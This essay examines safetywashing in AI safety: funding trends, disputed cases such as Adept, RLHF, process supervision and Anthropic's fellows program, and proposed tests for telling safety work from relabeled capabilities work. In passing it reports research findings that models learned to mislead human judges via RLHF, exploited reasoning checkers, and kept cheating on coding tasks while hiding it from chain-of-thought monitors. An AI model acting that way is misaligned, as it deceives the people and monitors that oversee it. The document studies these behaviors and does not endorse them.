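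The clearest recent case of new researchers entering AI safety comes from mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported in September 2026 that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, was founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. A number theorist who joins has no capabilities research to relabel as safety work. But these figures are hiring targets, and the mathematicians will still have to find problems where their skills are useful.

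Funding for AI safety can also grow without adding new researchers. Resolution, a research organization that aims for well-founded confidence that advanced AI is aligned, received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to Resolution, its researchers include people from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, another safety research group. These people were already doing safety research. Resolution is hiring more theorists and engineers, some of whom may come from other fields, but all of Resolution would count as growth in a tally of new organizations or grant money.

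### Money already granted

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, provides some of the best figures on grants. It directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of more than 50% (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). These totals include global health and animal welfare, so they don't measure spending on AI safety.

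In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient employee who posts as lukeprog (2026) gave a narrower figure, a forecast in May of about $1 billion in AI grants during 2026 from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funding partner. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all spending on AI safety in 2017. The $1 billion forecast may cover some AI work that a strict definition of safety would exclude.

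Individual grants have grown as well. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it has made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks within the current calendar year. The Resolution grant is its largest ever for AI safety. Coefficient also encourages the groups it supports to consider higher salaries and larger budgets for computing power. This may be a good use of money, but it means that funding can double without doubling the number of researchers. For example, a ten-person group could use a larger grant to raise salaries by half and rent more computers without hiring anyone.

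Counts of grants also leave out what companies spend on their own safety teams and what investors put into new firms, including firms that Singh describes as pursuing "safe superintelligence". Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, could help researchers see which recipients are new. They would need other records to find out what those recipients did before.

### Money promised and money projected

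Much larger sums have only been pledged. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion in 2026 but paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024, the latest year with public tax records. The 2026 plan includes disease research, jobs and community programs. Even the resilience program covers protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics as well as making AI models safe, so the pledge does not show how much will go to safety research.

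Anthropic's stock market listing has made similar promises more valuable. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* notes that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The money could again go to causes ranging from global health to animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy interviewed for the article, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

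The biggest figure is an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rounded this to about $40 billion in the interview with Smith and pointed out that it is less than a tenth of all US philanthropy. The estimate covers all causes together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes it as a modeled projection rather than a commitment.

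80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* guesses that philanthropists had spent less than $5 billion in total on AI safety by the middle of 2026, and suggests that the field could soon receive that much every year. That would take about 13% of Ransohoff's $37 billion. This is plausible, since many of the donors made their money at companies where people worry about AI, but it depends on what they decide to do and what their shares are worth when they can sell them.

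### Whether grantmakers can spend it well

Grantmakers had trouble finding good projects even before the surge. Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder had too few grantmakers but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. lukeprog now says the main problem is the shortage of grantmakers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and hiring one fewer usually means the money goes unspent for another year.

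Several readers of lukeprog's post doubted this. The writer Scott Alexander named five organizations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why funders needed more staff to pay them. lukeprog replied that some such groups want money from other sources, some are waiting for a review, and some could do useful work with the money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Another reader, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and thought some grantmakers should do research instead. A Coefficient employee answered that 1,400 was too low and that Abramovitch had overlooked that grantmakers also bring new people into the field.

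How grantmakers find projects affects how easily relabeled work can get funded. lukeprog says that Coefficient has moved toward identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping to set up a new organization. It closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. A founder recruited for a particular task has less opportunity to present old work as safety research than someone answering an open call. But this method takes far more staff time per dollar granted and gives a few grantmakers a great deal of influence over what the field does.

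Funders are also making decisions faster. Coefficient says it has shortened its grant investigations. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker there, wrote in June that AI safety funders seemed to be less rigorous than a year earlier, though he stressed that this was his personal impression. Faster decisions could be worth the extra mistakes if time is short, but they also make it harder to spot a relabeled proposal in which only the introduction is new. In the incentive model, when there are many applications, a small loss of accuracy lets in many more relabeled projects.

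Policy groups may find the money even harder to absorb. Leicht counts only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations in Washington and says most of them use similar tactics and have an incentive to guard their territory. New donors could overfund these groups and provoke a political reaction, or hold back because they see nothing else to support. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, asks whether there are enough talented people to use the money and whether donors focus too much on finding them.

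The money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major safety funders have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hit most of the field's income at once. Groups that had expanded quickly would have to lay off people, including researchers who had left other careers to join. Another commenter replied that safety funding might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

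### Is safety displacing ethics?

Some critics object to the surge even where the safety work is genuine. They argue that it takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as through discrimination or surveillance. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Distraction Argument". Silva and Oduro make a version of it. They write that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics through political and financial influence, and that the safety field's idea of catastrophe leaves out racism against Black people.

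Their counts show that ethics research grew more slowly than safety research but did not shrink. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all accepted papers also rose slightly. But ethics made up about 90% of the combined safety and ethics papers in 2020 and only 49% in 2025, the first year in which safety papers outnumbered ethics papers. At the machine learning and language conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers while safety reached 6.4%. Paper counts can't show whether ethics research would have grown faster if safety had attracted less money, or whether the two drew on different people.

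Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these results are partly due to their rules, which generally classify work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also looked at the words authors used, regardless of how the paper was classified. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

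Some of the other papers found that safety measures themselves caused harm. For example, filters for toxic language can work badly for speakers of African American English. The authors presented these findings as ethics research, so a safety researcher who read only work labeled as safety could miss a failure of the field's own methods.

There is little sign in the figures that ethics researchers have relabeled their work as safety to attract funding. The number of ethics papers kept growing, and only about 9% of safety papers use any ethics vocabulary. Collaboration between the two fields is also uncommon. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the links between coauthors were within either the ethics or the safety community, and that a small number of people provided most of the links between the two.

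Research on AI's present harms has attracted its own new funding. EPIC's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* (2025) describes plans by Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, to give underrepresented people more influence over AI and to support work on privacy. In August 2026, NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reported that researchers worried about extinction and researchers worried about exploited workers were beginning to work together because both wanted companies to slow AI development.

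## Disputed cases of relabeling

A close look at a single project can sometimes show whether it is new work or old work under a new name, which yearly counts can't show. Critics have accused several well-known projects of presenting capabilities work as safety work. To judge such an accusation, readers need to know what the project's developers called safety, what the work contributed to capabilities, how its defenders respond, and which side the evidence supports.

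### The "safest path to general intelligence"

The company that Scholl left unnamed in 2022 was almost certainly Adept. *ACT-1* (2022), which announced Adept's first large model, describes the aim Scholl mentioned, a model that can use every software tool, API and web app. The phrase "safest path to general intelligence" comes from Adept's launch text of April 2022, which the blog New Savanna (2022) quotes.

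Adept gave two reasons for the claim. First, its models would operate existing software, so they would be much narrower than models that write text or make decisions by themselves, and this would make bias easier to reduce. Second, the product would let Adept learn people's preferences and collect their feedback at every step. Scholl mentioned the feedback but not the narrowness. Scholl also attributed to Adept an argument that people often want AI to act in the physical world, but that argument isn't in the passage New Savanna quotes.

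The first reason is weak, because a model that can operate every program isn't narrow. By September, Adept was defining general intelligence as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, and presenting ACT-1 as a first step toward it. The model worked through a browser extension and could carry out a one-sentence request in Salesforce, a program for managing customers, that might otherwise take more than ten clicks. It could also work in spreadsheets and look up facts it didn't know. Adept had earlier called this the safest path, but in the ACT-1 announcement it called it only "a practical path".

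The second reason is better, since learning from feedback is a real alignment method. Ashish Vaswani, Adept's chief scientist, told Fortune (2022) that the software would learn from human feedback as well as existing text. But Adept planned to judge its models by how well they satisfied users, and users of an office assistant are mostly satisfied when it completes their tasks. Adept acknowledged in its announcement that such systems could do harm if misused or misaligned, and promised careful, staged deployment, but it reported no safety tests.

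Other observers treated Adept as a product company. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) reported that it had raised $65 million and that its founding team included seven former members of Google Brain, Google's AI research group. In his newsletter *Import AI 293*, Clark (2022), one of Anthropic's founders, described Adept as a bet on how to make large models useful.

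The record therefore supports Scholl's description of Adept as a capabilities company, but it doesn't settle Scholl's guess that the project would make advanced AI less safe. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and some of its staff in 2024, and other companies later built the agents that Adept had imagined. These agents have brought new dangers, such as instructions that attackers hide in web pages. These dangers count against the word "safest", but another route to equally capable AI might have been no safer.

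### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case because its inventors were safety researchers and the method clearly helps with safety. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers the second model rates highly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. They hoped that people could one day give AI systems more important goals this way.

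The method proved very valuable commercially. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest version with the method took about 1.6% as much computing power as GPT-3's initial training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, investing in alignment was at that point more cost-effective than training larger models.

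OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. Critics on LessWrong argued that the method had made language models much easier to sell and so had brought dangerous systems closer.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. Christiano expected two serious problems: people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a model might behave well only until it had a chance to do harm. Many proposed solutions, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, still involve training on expensive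 judgments, so Christiano argued that researchers needed a working basic version first.

Christiano also doubted that RLHF had sped up AI very much, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it became valuable. Safety researchers were few and weren't trying to accelerate AI, so their accidental contribution was probably small. Any delay might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more suddenly. But Christiano didn't defend all work on RLHF, and warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

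Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the RLHF models to models trained only by imitation, so the two methods weren't equivalent for users. The claim that others would have developed RLHF without Christiano's team is plausible, but nobody can test it.

The effect on general capabilities is easier to check, because developers can compare one model before and after the training. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that the model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. General capability hardly changed, so an improvement in refusing harmful requests would count as differential progress. OpenAI also reported that the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy much less closely after RLHF.

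Later research confirmed Christiano's first worry. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge, under time pressure, answers a model gave before and after RLHF. The training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long passages and 18.3% for programming problems. A company that reported only the approval ratings would have presented this as an improvement in alignment.

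RLHF is a poor example of relabeling because its inventors started with a safety problem and built something new to address it. Critics mainly object that it made models more useful, which exam scores don't measure. GPT-4 scored about as well on exams before RLHF as after it, but far fewer people would have paid to use the earlier version. A method can pass the test for differential progress and still bring in revenue that funds larger models.

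### Rewarding each step of reasoning

In May 2023, OpenAI openly advertised a safety method as good for capability. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, it reported that the method had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a model safer, so a negative tax means that the safer method also performed better.

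Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. OpenAI argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A model rewarded only for results might reach them in a way that people would reject if they saw it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, compared two ways of training a model to check solutions. Human labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, and the researchers trained one checker on these labels. They trained the other only on whether final answers were correct. A version of GPT-4 then wrote many solutions to each test problem, up to 1,860 for the main test, and each checker picked the one it rated highest. The simplest alternative to using a checker was to take the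 most common answer.

| How the solution was chosen | 500 competition mathematics problems | 224 newer science and mathematics exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Checker trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Checker trained on each step | 78.2% | 72.9% |

All three methods chose from the same model's solutions, so the differences in their results can't be due to a more capable model. The two checkers had different training data, but feedback on each step also did better in smaller experiments with matched data.

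However, every number in the table is a share of correct answers. A claim about an alignment tax needs evidence about both capability and safety, but the experiment showed only a gain in capability, and the researchers argued for the gain in safety without measuring it. They also didn't use the checker to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't see whether process supervision makes a model's own reasoning more honest or easier to follow.

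In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school mathematics and counted faulty reasoning separately from wrong answers. Feedback on final answers and feedback on each step led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the steps right as well required feedback on each step or a checker that had learned to imitate it. Their best model used faulty reasoning in 3.4% of its solutions with correct final answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best. Checking only final answers would have missed this improvement, though sound reasoning in school mathematics does not make a model safe.

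In response to the charge that its paper was ordinary capabilities research, OpenAI reasonably argued that companies are under pressure to release their most capable model, so they are more likely to adopt a safety method that doesn't make the model less capable. But the paper measures only mathematics scores, which makes it a good example of what Ren and colleagues call repackaged capabilities research.

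Related methods soon appeared in work with no safety purpose. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced the human labelers with a program that rated each step by how often it led to a correct answer. Training on these ratings raised a small model's score from 77.9% to 84.1% on school mathematics and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

It is unclear whether the 2023 paper led to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering and have driven much of the progress since 2024. Lightman and some of his coauthors worked on o1, OpenAI's first such model, but that doesn't prove o1 used the paper's method, and OpenAI hasn't published how it rewarded o1's reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did publish its approach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process supervision among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether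 one was correct, and models learned to exploit the checker. DeepSeek mainly rewarded final answers instead.

The safety argument has also become more complicated. When OpenAI released o1, it said that it couldn't train the model's chain of thought to follow company policies or user preferences, because it wanted to read the model's unaltered thoughts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested the danger of training a model's reasoning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. This shows that rewarding reasoning that people approve of can make the reasoning less informative. It doesn't refute the 2023 claim, because marking the steps of a proof as correct or incorrect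 is a different kind of pressure.

### Companies founded to build safe superintelligence

New companies that put safety in their names or mission statements are harder to judge than process supervision, which came with a published experiment. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and a coauthor of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others in June 2024. According to Singh, it raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion. A further $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia brought its total funding to $8 billion.

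Safe Superintelligence's funding is more than philanthropists had spent on AI safety in total by the middle of 2026, if 80,000 Hours is right that they had spent less than $5 billion. Counting the company as a safety organization would therefore more than double the field's historical funding.

The company describes its work as both safety and capabilities research. In its founding statement, it promised to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Its defense is structural, since it planned to release no product before superintelligence and so would have no customers to satisfy or release dates to meet. This could remove some of the pressure that makes other developers cut corners. But investors who value a company without products at $32 billion presumably expect it to build something very powerful.

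Sutskever has also given a technical reason for treating the two aims as one. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's models generalize much worse than people do, and suggested that several alignment problems might come down to unreliable generalization. For instance, a model that has learned human values from examples might apply them badly in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, better generalization would make a model safer, but it would also help the model learn almost everything else, so a lab working on it would be doing capabilities research too.

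Published results could show which effect was larger, but Singh's account of the company in October 2026 mentions none. A lack of published results is fairly common among new research companies. Of the 29 that Singh describes, only slightly more than half had published code, often for demonstrations, and fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Secrecy may be sensible for a lab that has found a dangerous technique, but it leaves outsiders with only the company's word that the effect on safety is larger.

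Some organizations with aims similar to Safe Superintelligence's say more about how their systems would be safe. Conjecture, a startup, has investigated designs that limit an AI's abilities and make it reason in ways people can follow. The nonprofit Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is looking for safety mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyze before anyone uses the system. Both approaches may fail, but an expert could find a mistake in a proposed limit or guarantee, which isn't possible with a bare promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. Safe Superintelligence's claim is unverified, but so far it has not been shown to be safetywashing.

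### The dispute over Anthropic's fellows program

Safetywashing can also be hard to judge when the research is public and the people involved know one another. One dispute took place on *evhub's Shortform*, the LessWrong page of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. In August 2025 Hubinger encouraged readers to apply to the company's fellows program, which pays people to do safety research with mentors. Hubinger praised the program's research and training, and said it was probably Anthropic's main source of recruits for safety roles.

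A commenter whom others called Joseph replied that two papers from the last round weren't about AI safety. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models sometimes do worse on a problem when they reason longer. It included a test of self-preservation, but Joseph thought most of the paper had nothing to do with safety.

Joseph had a more serious objection to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The paper presents a way to train a model without human labels by searching for a set of answers that are consistent with one another and help predict each other. Its summary mentions improving the training of the most advanced models. Joseph considered this about as useful for capabilities as research could be.

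The paper included tests that sound like safety tests, but Joseph argued that they measured something else. Joseph considered TruthfulQA a test of knowledge more than of honesty, which fits the 2024 benchmark results. The other dataset, Alpaca, consists almost entirely of innocent requests, such as designing a sudoku puzzle, so it can't show whether a model has become less harmful.

Some people also defended the method as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Joseph answered that a model with bad goals could give consistent answers too, so consistency wouldn't pass on good values. Joseph added that, by the defenders' reasoning, any method that uses AI to help train better AI would count as safety research. However, the paper does address a real safety problem. Its lead author had also led the 2024 study in which RLHF made models better at misleading people,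 and a method that doesn't need human judges can't reward a model for fooling them. This doesn't establish whether the method would keep a very capable model honest.

Another commenter, addressed as Thomas, didn't mind if about one project in six turned out not to be about safety and another one in six served both safety and other purposes. Research often ends up somewhere other than where it began, and the inverse scaling work came from a long-running project with strong connections to safety. Thomas also asked whether fellows who had spent months on a project should publish nothing because the interesting results weren't about safety. Someone objected in reply that applicants should know beforehand that projects might not be about safety, since a fellow might otherwise have to decide whether to refuse one, and called the program a central example of safetywashing.

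Thomas then argued that safetywashing in the public-relations sense requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" makes as little sense as accidental first-degree murder. A researcher who knew several of the papers' authors agreed that the charge was unfair. This researcher was confident that the authors cared about safety, guessed that both papers did more good than harm, and considered the word "safetywashing" a personal attack on the authors' motives.

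The main opponent was Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong. Habryka had criticized Anthropic before. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Habryka as worried about the company's alignment plan. Habryka acknowledged not having looked into the two papers, but objected to a rule of debate that made it harder to suggest commercial bias than to suggest an ordinary mistake.

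Everyone would be suspicious of results from "cigarette safety" researchers employed by a large tobacco company, and Habryka thought researchers at an AI company with billions of dollars at stake deserved similar suspicion. This didn't require a conspiracy, since the statisticians at tobacco companies had probably found ways to see their own work as honest. Habryka therefore used "safetywashing" for research whose errors tend to favor the employer's money or reputation, whether or not the researchers notice.

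The researcher who knew the authors thought the comparison failed because tobacco scientists generally hadn't spent years in a community worried about cigarettes before joining the industry, while Anthropic's senior safety researchers had often come from a community worried about AI. They could still be wrong, perhaps because they shared a distorted view of the evidence. But if they were deliberately misleading the public, some would probably have resigned and said so. Honest error was the simpler explanation, and anyone proposing a more complicated one should have to give more evidence.

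Habryka disputed both the comparison and the inference from silence. Most fellows hadn't spent years in the safety community, and even tobacco researchers had probably begun their careers intending to be honest. Habryka also claimed to have talked to people who had worked closely with Anthropic and would describe its safety work as safetywashing, but who kept quiet partly because of nondisclosure agreements. Nobody else in the discussion could check this claim, and Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to enforce the agreements. Habryka's more general point, that insiders can stay silent about problems they know of, is easier to accept. Many insiders knew of the recklessness at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, but few people had spoken publicly about it.

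The appeal to simplicity works against an accusation of deliberate deception, which needs evidence that someone knew the truth, but it works less well against a claim of unconscious bias. Everyone agrees that the commercial incentives exist, so it isn't much of an extra assumption that they influence people. The researcher partly agreed and said that a statement such as "probably wrong, biased for various reasons, with a 10% chance of intentional safetywashing" would be much less objectionable.

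Habryka's definition could in principle be tested, because honest mistakes should sometimes harm the company. Suppose independent reviewers found ten serious errors in a company's safety research, and each was equally likely to favor or harm the company. The chance that at least nine would favor it is

$$\frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 1.1\%$$

A result that lopsided would be good evidence of bias, even if every researcher was sincere. One disputed paper can't provide this evidence. The reviewers would also have to agree on what counts as an error, which the people arguing about the two papers couldn't do.

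Bias could also arise without anyone changing their mind. One person considering applying to the program suggested that those willing to do short-term safety research at a company might be the ones who don't see how it could backfire. This person felt drawn to work that others would respect, but was leaning toward thinking their own practical ideas would do more harm than good. If enough people with such doubts stay away, the remaining researchers can all be honest and still be too optimistic as a group.

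Several people thought the real disagreement was about blame. One argued that someone who gives a tobacco company a fig leaf is responsible for doing so, even if they have sincerely rationalized the job. Another thought that accusations make people defensive and that showing them the harm would work better. In 2023, a commenter on *Beware safety-washing* had worried that the word could be used to attack anyone with a different approach to AI safety, because outsiders can't judge whether a company's approach is wrong as objectively as they can measure its carbon emissions. The post's author agreed that this was a danger.

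### How far these cases can be generalized

Critics choose cases that look suspicious, so even a long list of convincing ones wouldn't show how common safetywashing is. Finding that out would require picking projects at random and judging them all by the same standard.

The fellows dispute is the only case here in which the doubtful papers can be compared with a total, since Thomas counted them as two of about six. Even if Joseph was right about both, and the six were a random sample of the program's research, the true share of such papers could be anywhere from about 4% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval). The early papers may also no longer be typical, because the program has grown a great deal. According to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship.

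Individual cases can still show that the pattern is possible. Adept called a general capabilities project the safest path to general intelligence, and OpenAI announced a negative alignment tax based on mathematics scores. The cases also show that judging them fairly takes a lot of information. Critics and defenders of RLHF had a public method, a comparison of the same model before and after training, and the inventor's account of the reasons for it, and they still disagreed about whether RLHF had made the world safer.

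## Ways to tell safety work from relabeled capabilities work

A funder usually knows far less about a proposal than the people who argued over RLHF knew about that method, and may have hundreds of proposals to read, so it needs quicker tests. It can have applicants fill in a questionnaire, check which benchmarks they use, ask for a comparison on a single model, or ask whether a company would do the work anyway. Each test would catch some relabeled work but also reject some genuine safety work.

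### A questionnaire for safety papers

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* includes a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet. Researchers fill it in and attach it to a paper that they claim reduces existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight of its 15 questions concern how the work would make advanced AI safer, six concern whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

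The questions on capabilities are the most useful for catching relabeled work. Researchers must explain in writing how their work improves safety more than capabilities, and describe one way it could speed up capabilities. They also tick a box for each of the following that applies:

- The work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- It helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or helpfulness.
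- The skill is one that general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts in people.
- The work improves safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities.

The mathematics group from the earlier example relabeled its experiments as research on supervising advanced AI. If the group filled in the sheet honestly, it would tick all four boxes and then have to explain why the work still helps safety more than capabilities.

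Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on deliberately altered images. They ticked none of the four boxes, because the method lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They mentioned that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but didn't count this against the paper because it wasn't part of that work. This reasoning is defensible, but a less careful researcher could use it to ignore every later use of a method.

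The adversarial training paper got a tick in a different box, for methods that greatly reduce capability or economic value, because companies may refuse to use them. A method that makes models more helpful also gets a tick, so few practical methods would have no ticks. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive, but a hurried funder might just count ticks. The sheet also covers only existential risk, so much of the research on bias would look irrelevant.

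Hendrycks recommended the sheets in the comments on Scholl's post in 2022. They reminded a commenter called Bird Concept of the safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology classes, where most students ran the studies they wanted to run and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. Bird Concept also criticized one of Hendrycks's example sheets, from a paper on forecasting with AI. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence that AI creates, and an argument that general could make almost any AI paper look relevant. Bird Concept had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI and had given it up as unimportant for alignment. Bird Concept expected the sheets to increase safetywashing if they became common, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

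A commenter who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the sheets, but thought vague conversations and blog posts were easier to exploit. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and Bird Concept would have had nothing in writing to criticize. The commenter suggested requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or seek safety funding, so that other researchers would have no new reason to mention AI safety.

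That limit would help less during a surge, when the money gives people a reason to mention safety. The sheets' effect on relabeling would then depend mostly on the reviewers. In the earlier example, relabeling a proposal for a $100,000 grant had an expected profit of $15,000. A sheet that took $1,000 worth of time to fill in would only reduce this to $14,000. But if reviewers used the answers to cut their acceptance rate for relabeled proposals from 20% to 5%, the researcher would expect to lose $1,000.

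There seems to be no evidence that the sheets have changed what anyone works on. Hendrycks reported that the group that created the sheets had begun including them in its own papers, but these researchers already cared about the distinction.

### Benchmarks that capability alone can't improve

Ren and colleagues recommend checking the benchmark instead of the paper. They want people who create safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with general capabilities, and to look for safety properties where this correlation is low. They also want developers to claim better safety only if they have made differential progress, and to recheck the correlations as new training methods appear. This test takes reviewers little effort, because someone has to calculate the correlation only once per benchmark. If the mathematics group proposed to measure its success with GPQA, a reviewer could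 look up the high correlation and ask for other evidence.

Ren and colleagues prefer well-designed benchmarks to rules about how to use them, because people ignore the rules, as Google DeepMind did when it used BBQ's comparison questions to measure safety. A better benchmark would remove the effect of capability from the score, as RMS calibration error and MASK are meant to do. Even a developer who ignored the instructions would then find it harder to get a good score just by training a larger model.

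A funder that banned benchmarks highly correlated with capabilities would reject some good research, including oversight experiments that use difficult exam questions only as material. A benchmark's creators could also make the correlation look low by choosing which models to include, because small samples can give very different results. Wang and colleagues found this with R-Judge.

Careless measurement has the same effect. If capability is measured accurately but the safety scores contain random errors, then for an ordinary correlation

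$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

where reliability is the share of the variation in safety scores that isn't random error. Suppose a safety property has a true correlation of 0.8 with capability. If three-quarters of the variation in the scores is random, the measured correlation is only 0.4, right at the threshold for a low correlation. Reviewers should therefore also ask how much a model's score changes when someone repeats the test.

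Some later benchmark papers address this issue. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which presents a new alignment test, cites the 2024 findings when describing the weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, reports that models better at following instructions generally behaved more safely. The comparison includes only runs with a clear safe or unsafe outcome, so agents don't look safe merely because they failed at the task. Ren and colleagues wanted roughly this kind of reporting, but nothing suggests that their advice prompted it.

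Ren and colleagues' 2024 study had a clearer influence on *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which examines how reinforcement learning can make models behave harmfully. The 2026 paper used their data and code to choose nine benchmarks that resist safetywashing, including tests of sycophancy, bias and jailbreaks. But most of the nine failed to predict the harmful behavior that emerged in training. Many of them also had very low correlations with one another, apart from the three jailbreak tests, so a model's result on one was a poor guide to its results on the others.

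### Comparing a method with the same model left untreated

Researchers can measure differential progress more directly by comparing the same model with and without a safety method. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring the change in general capabilities as well as in safety. The untreated model is important to the comparison because safety training can backfire. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites a case in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the model it came from.

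For example, suppose a model scores 60 on a safety test, which is typical for its capability. Method A raises the score to 70 and leaves capability unchanged. Method B raises the score to 75 but also makes the model more capable, and models that capable typically score 74 without special safety work.

| | Safety score | Score expected from capability | Differential effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 60 | 60 | 0 |
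| With method A | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| With method B | 75 | 74 | 1 |

Method A has the larger differential effect, because one would expect the gain in capability to produce 14 of method B's 15 points but none of method A's 10. Method B would look better if the developer published only the safety scores.

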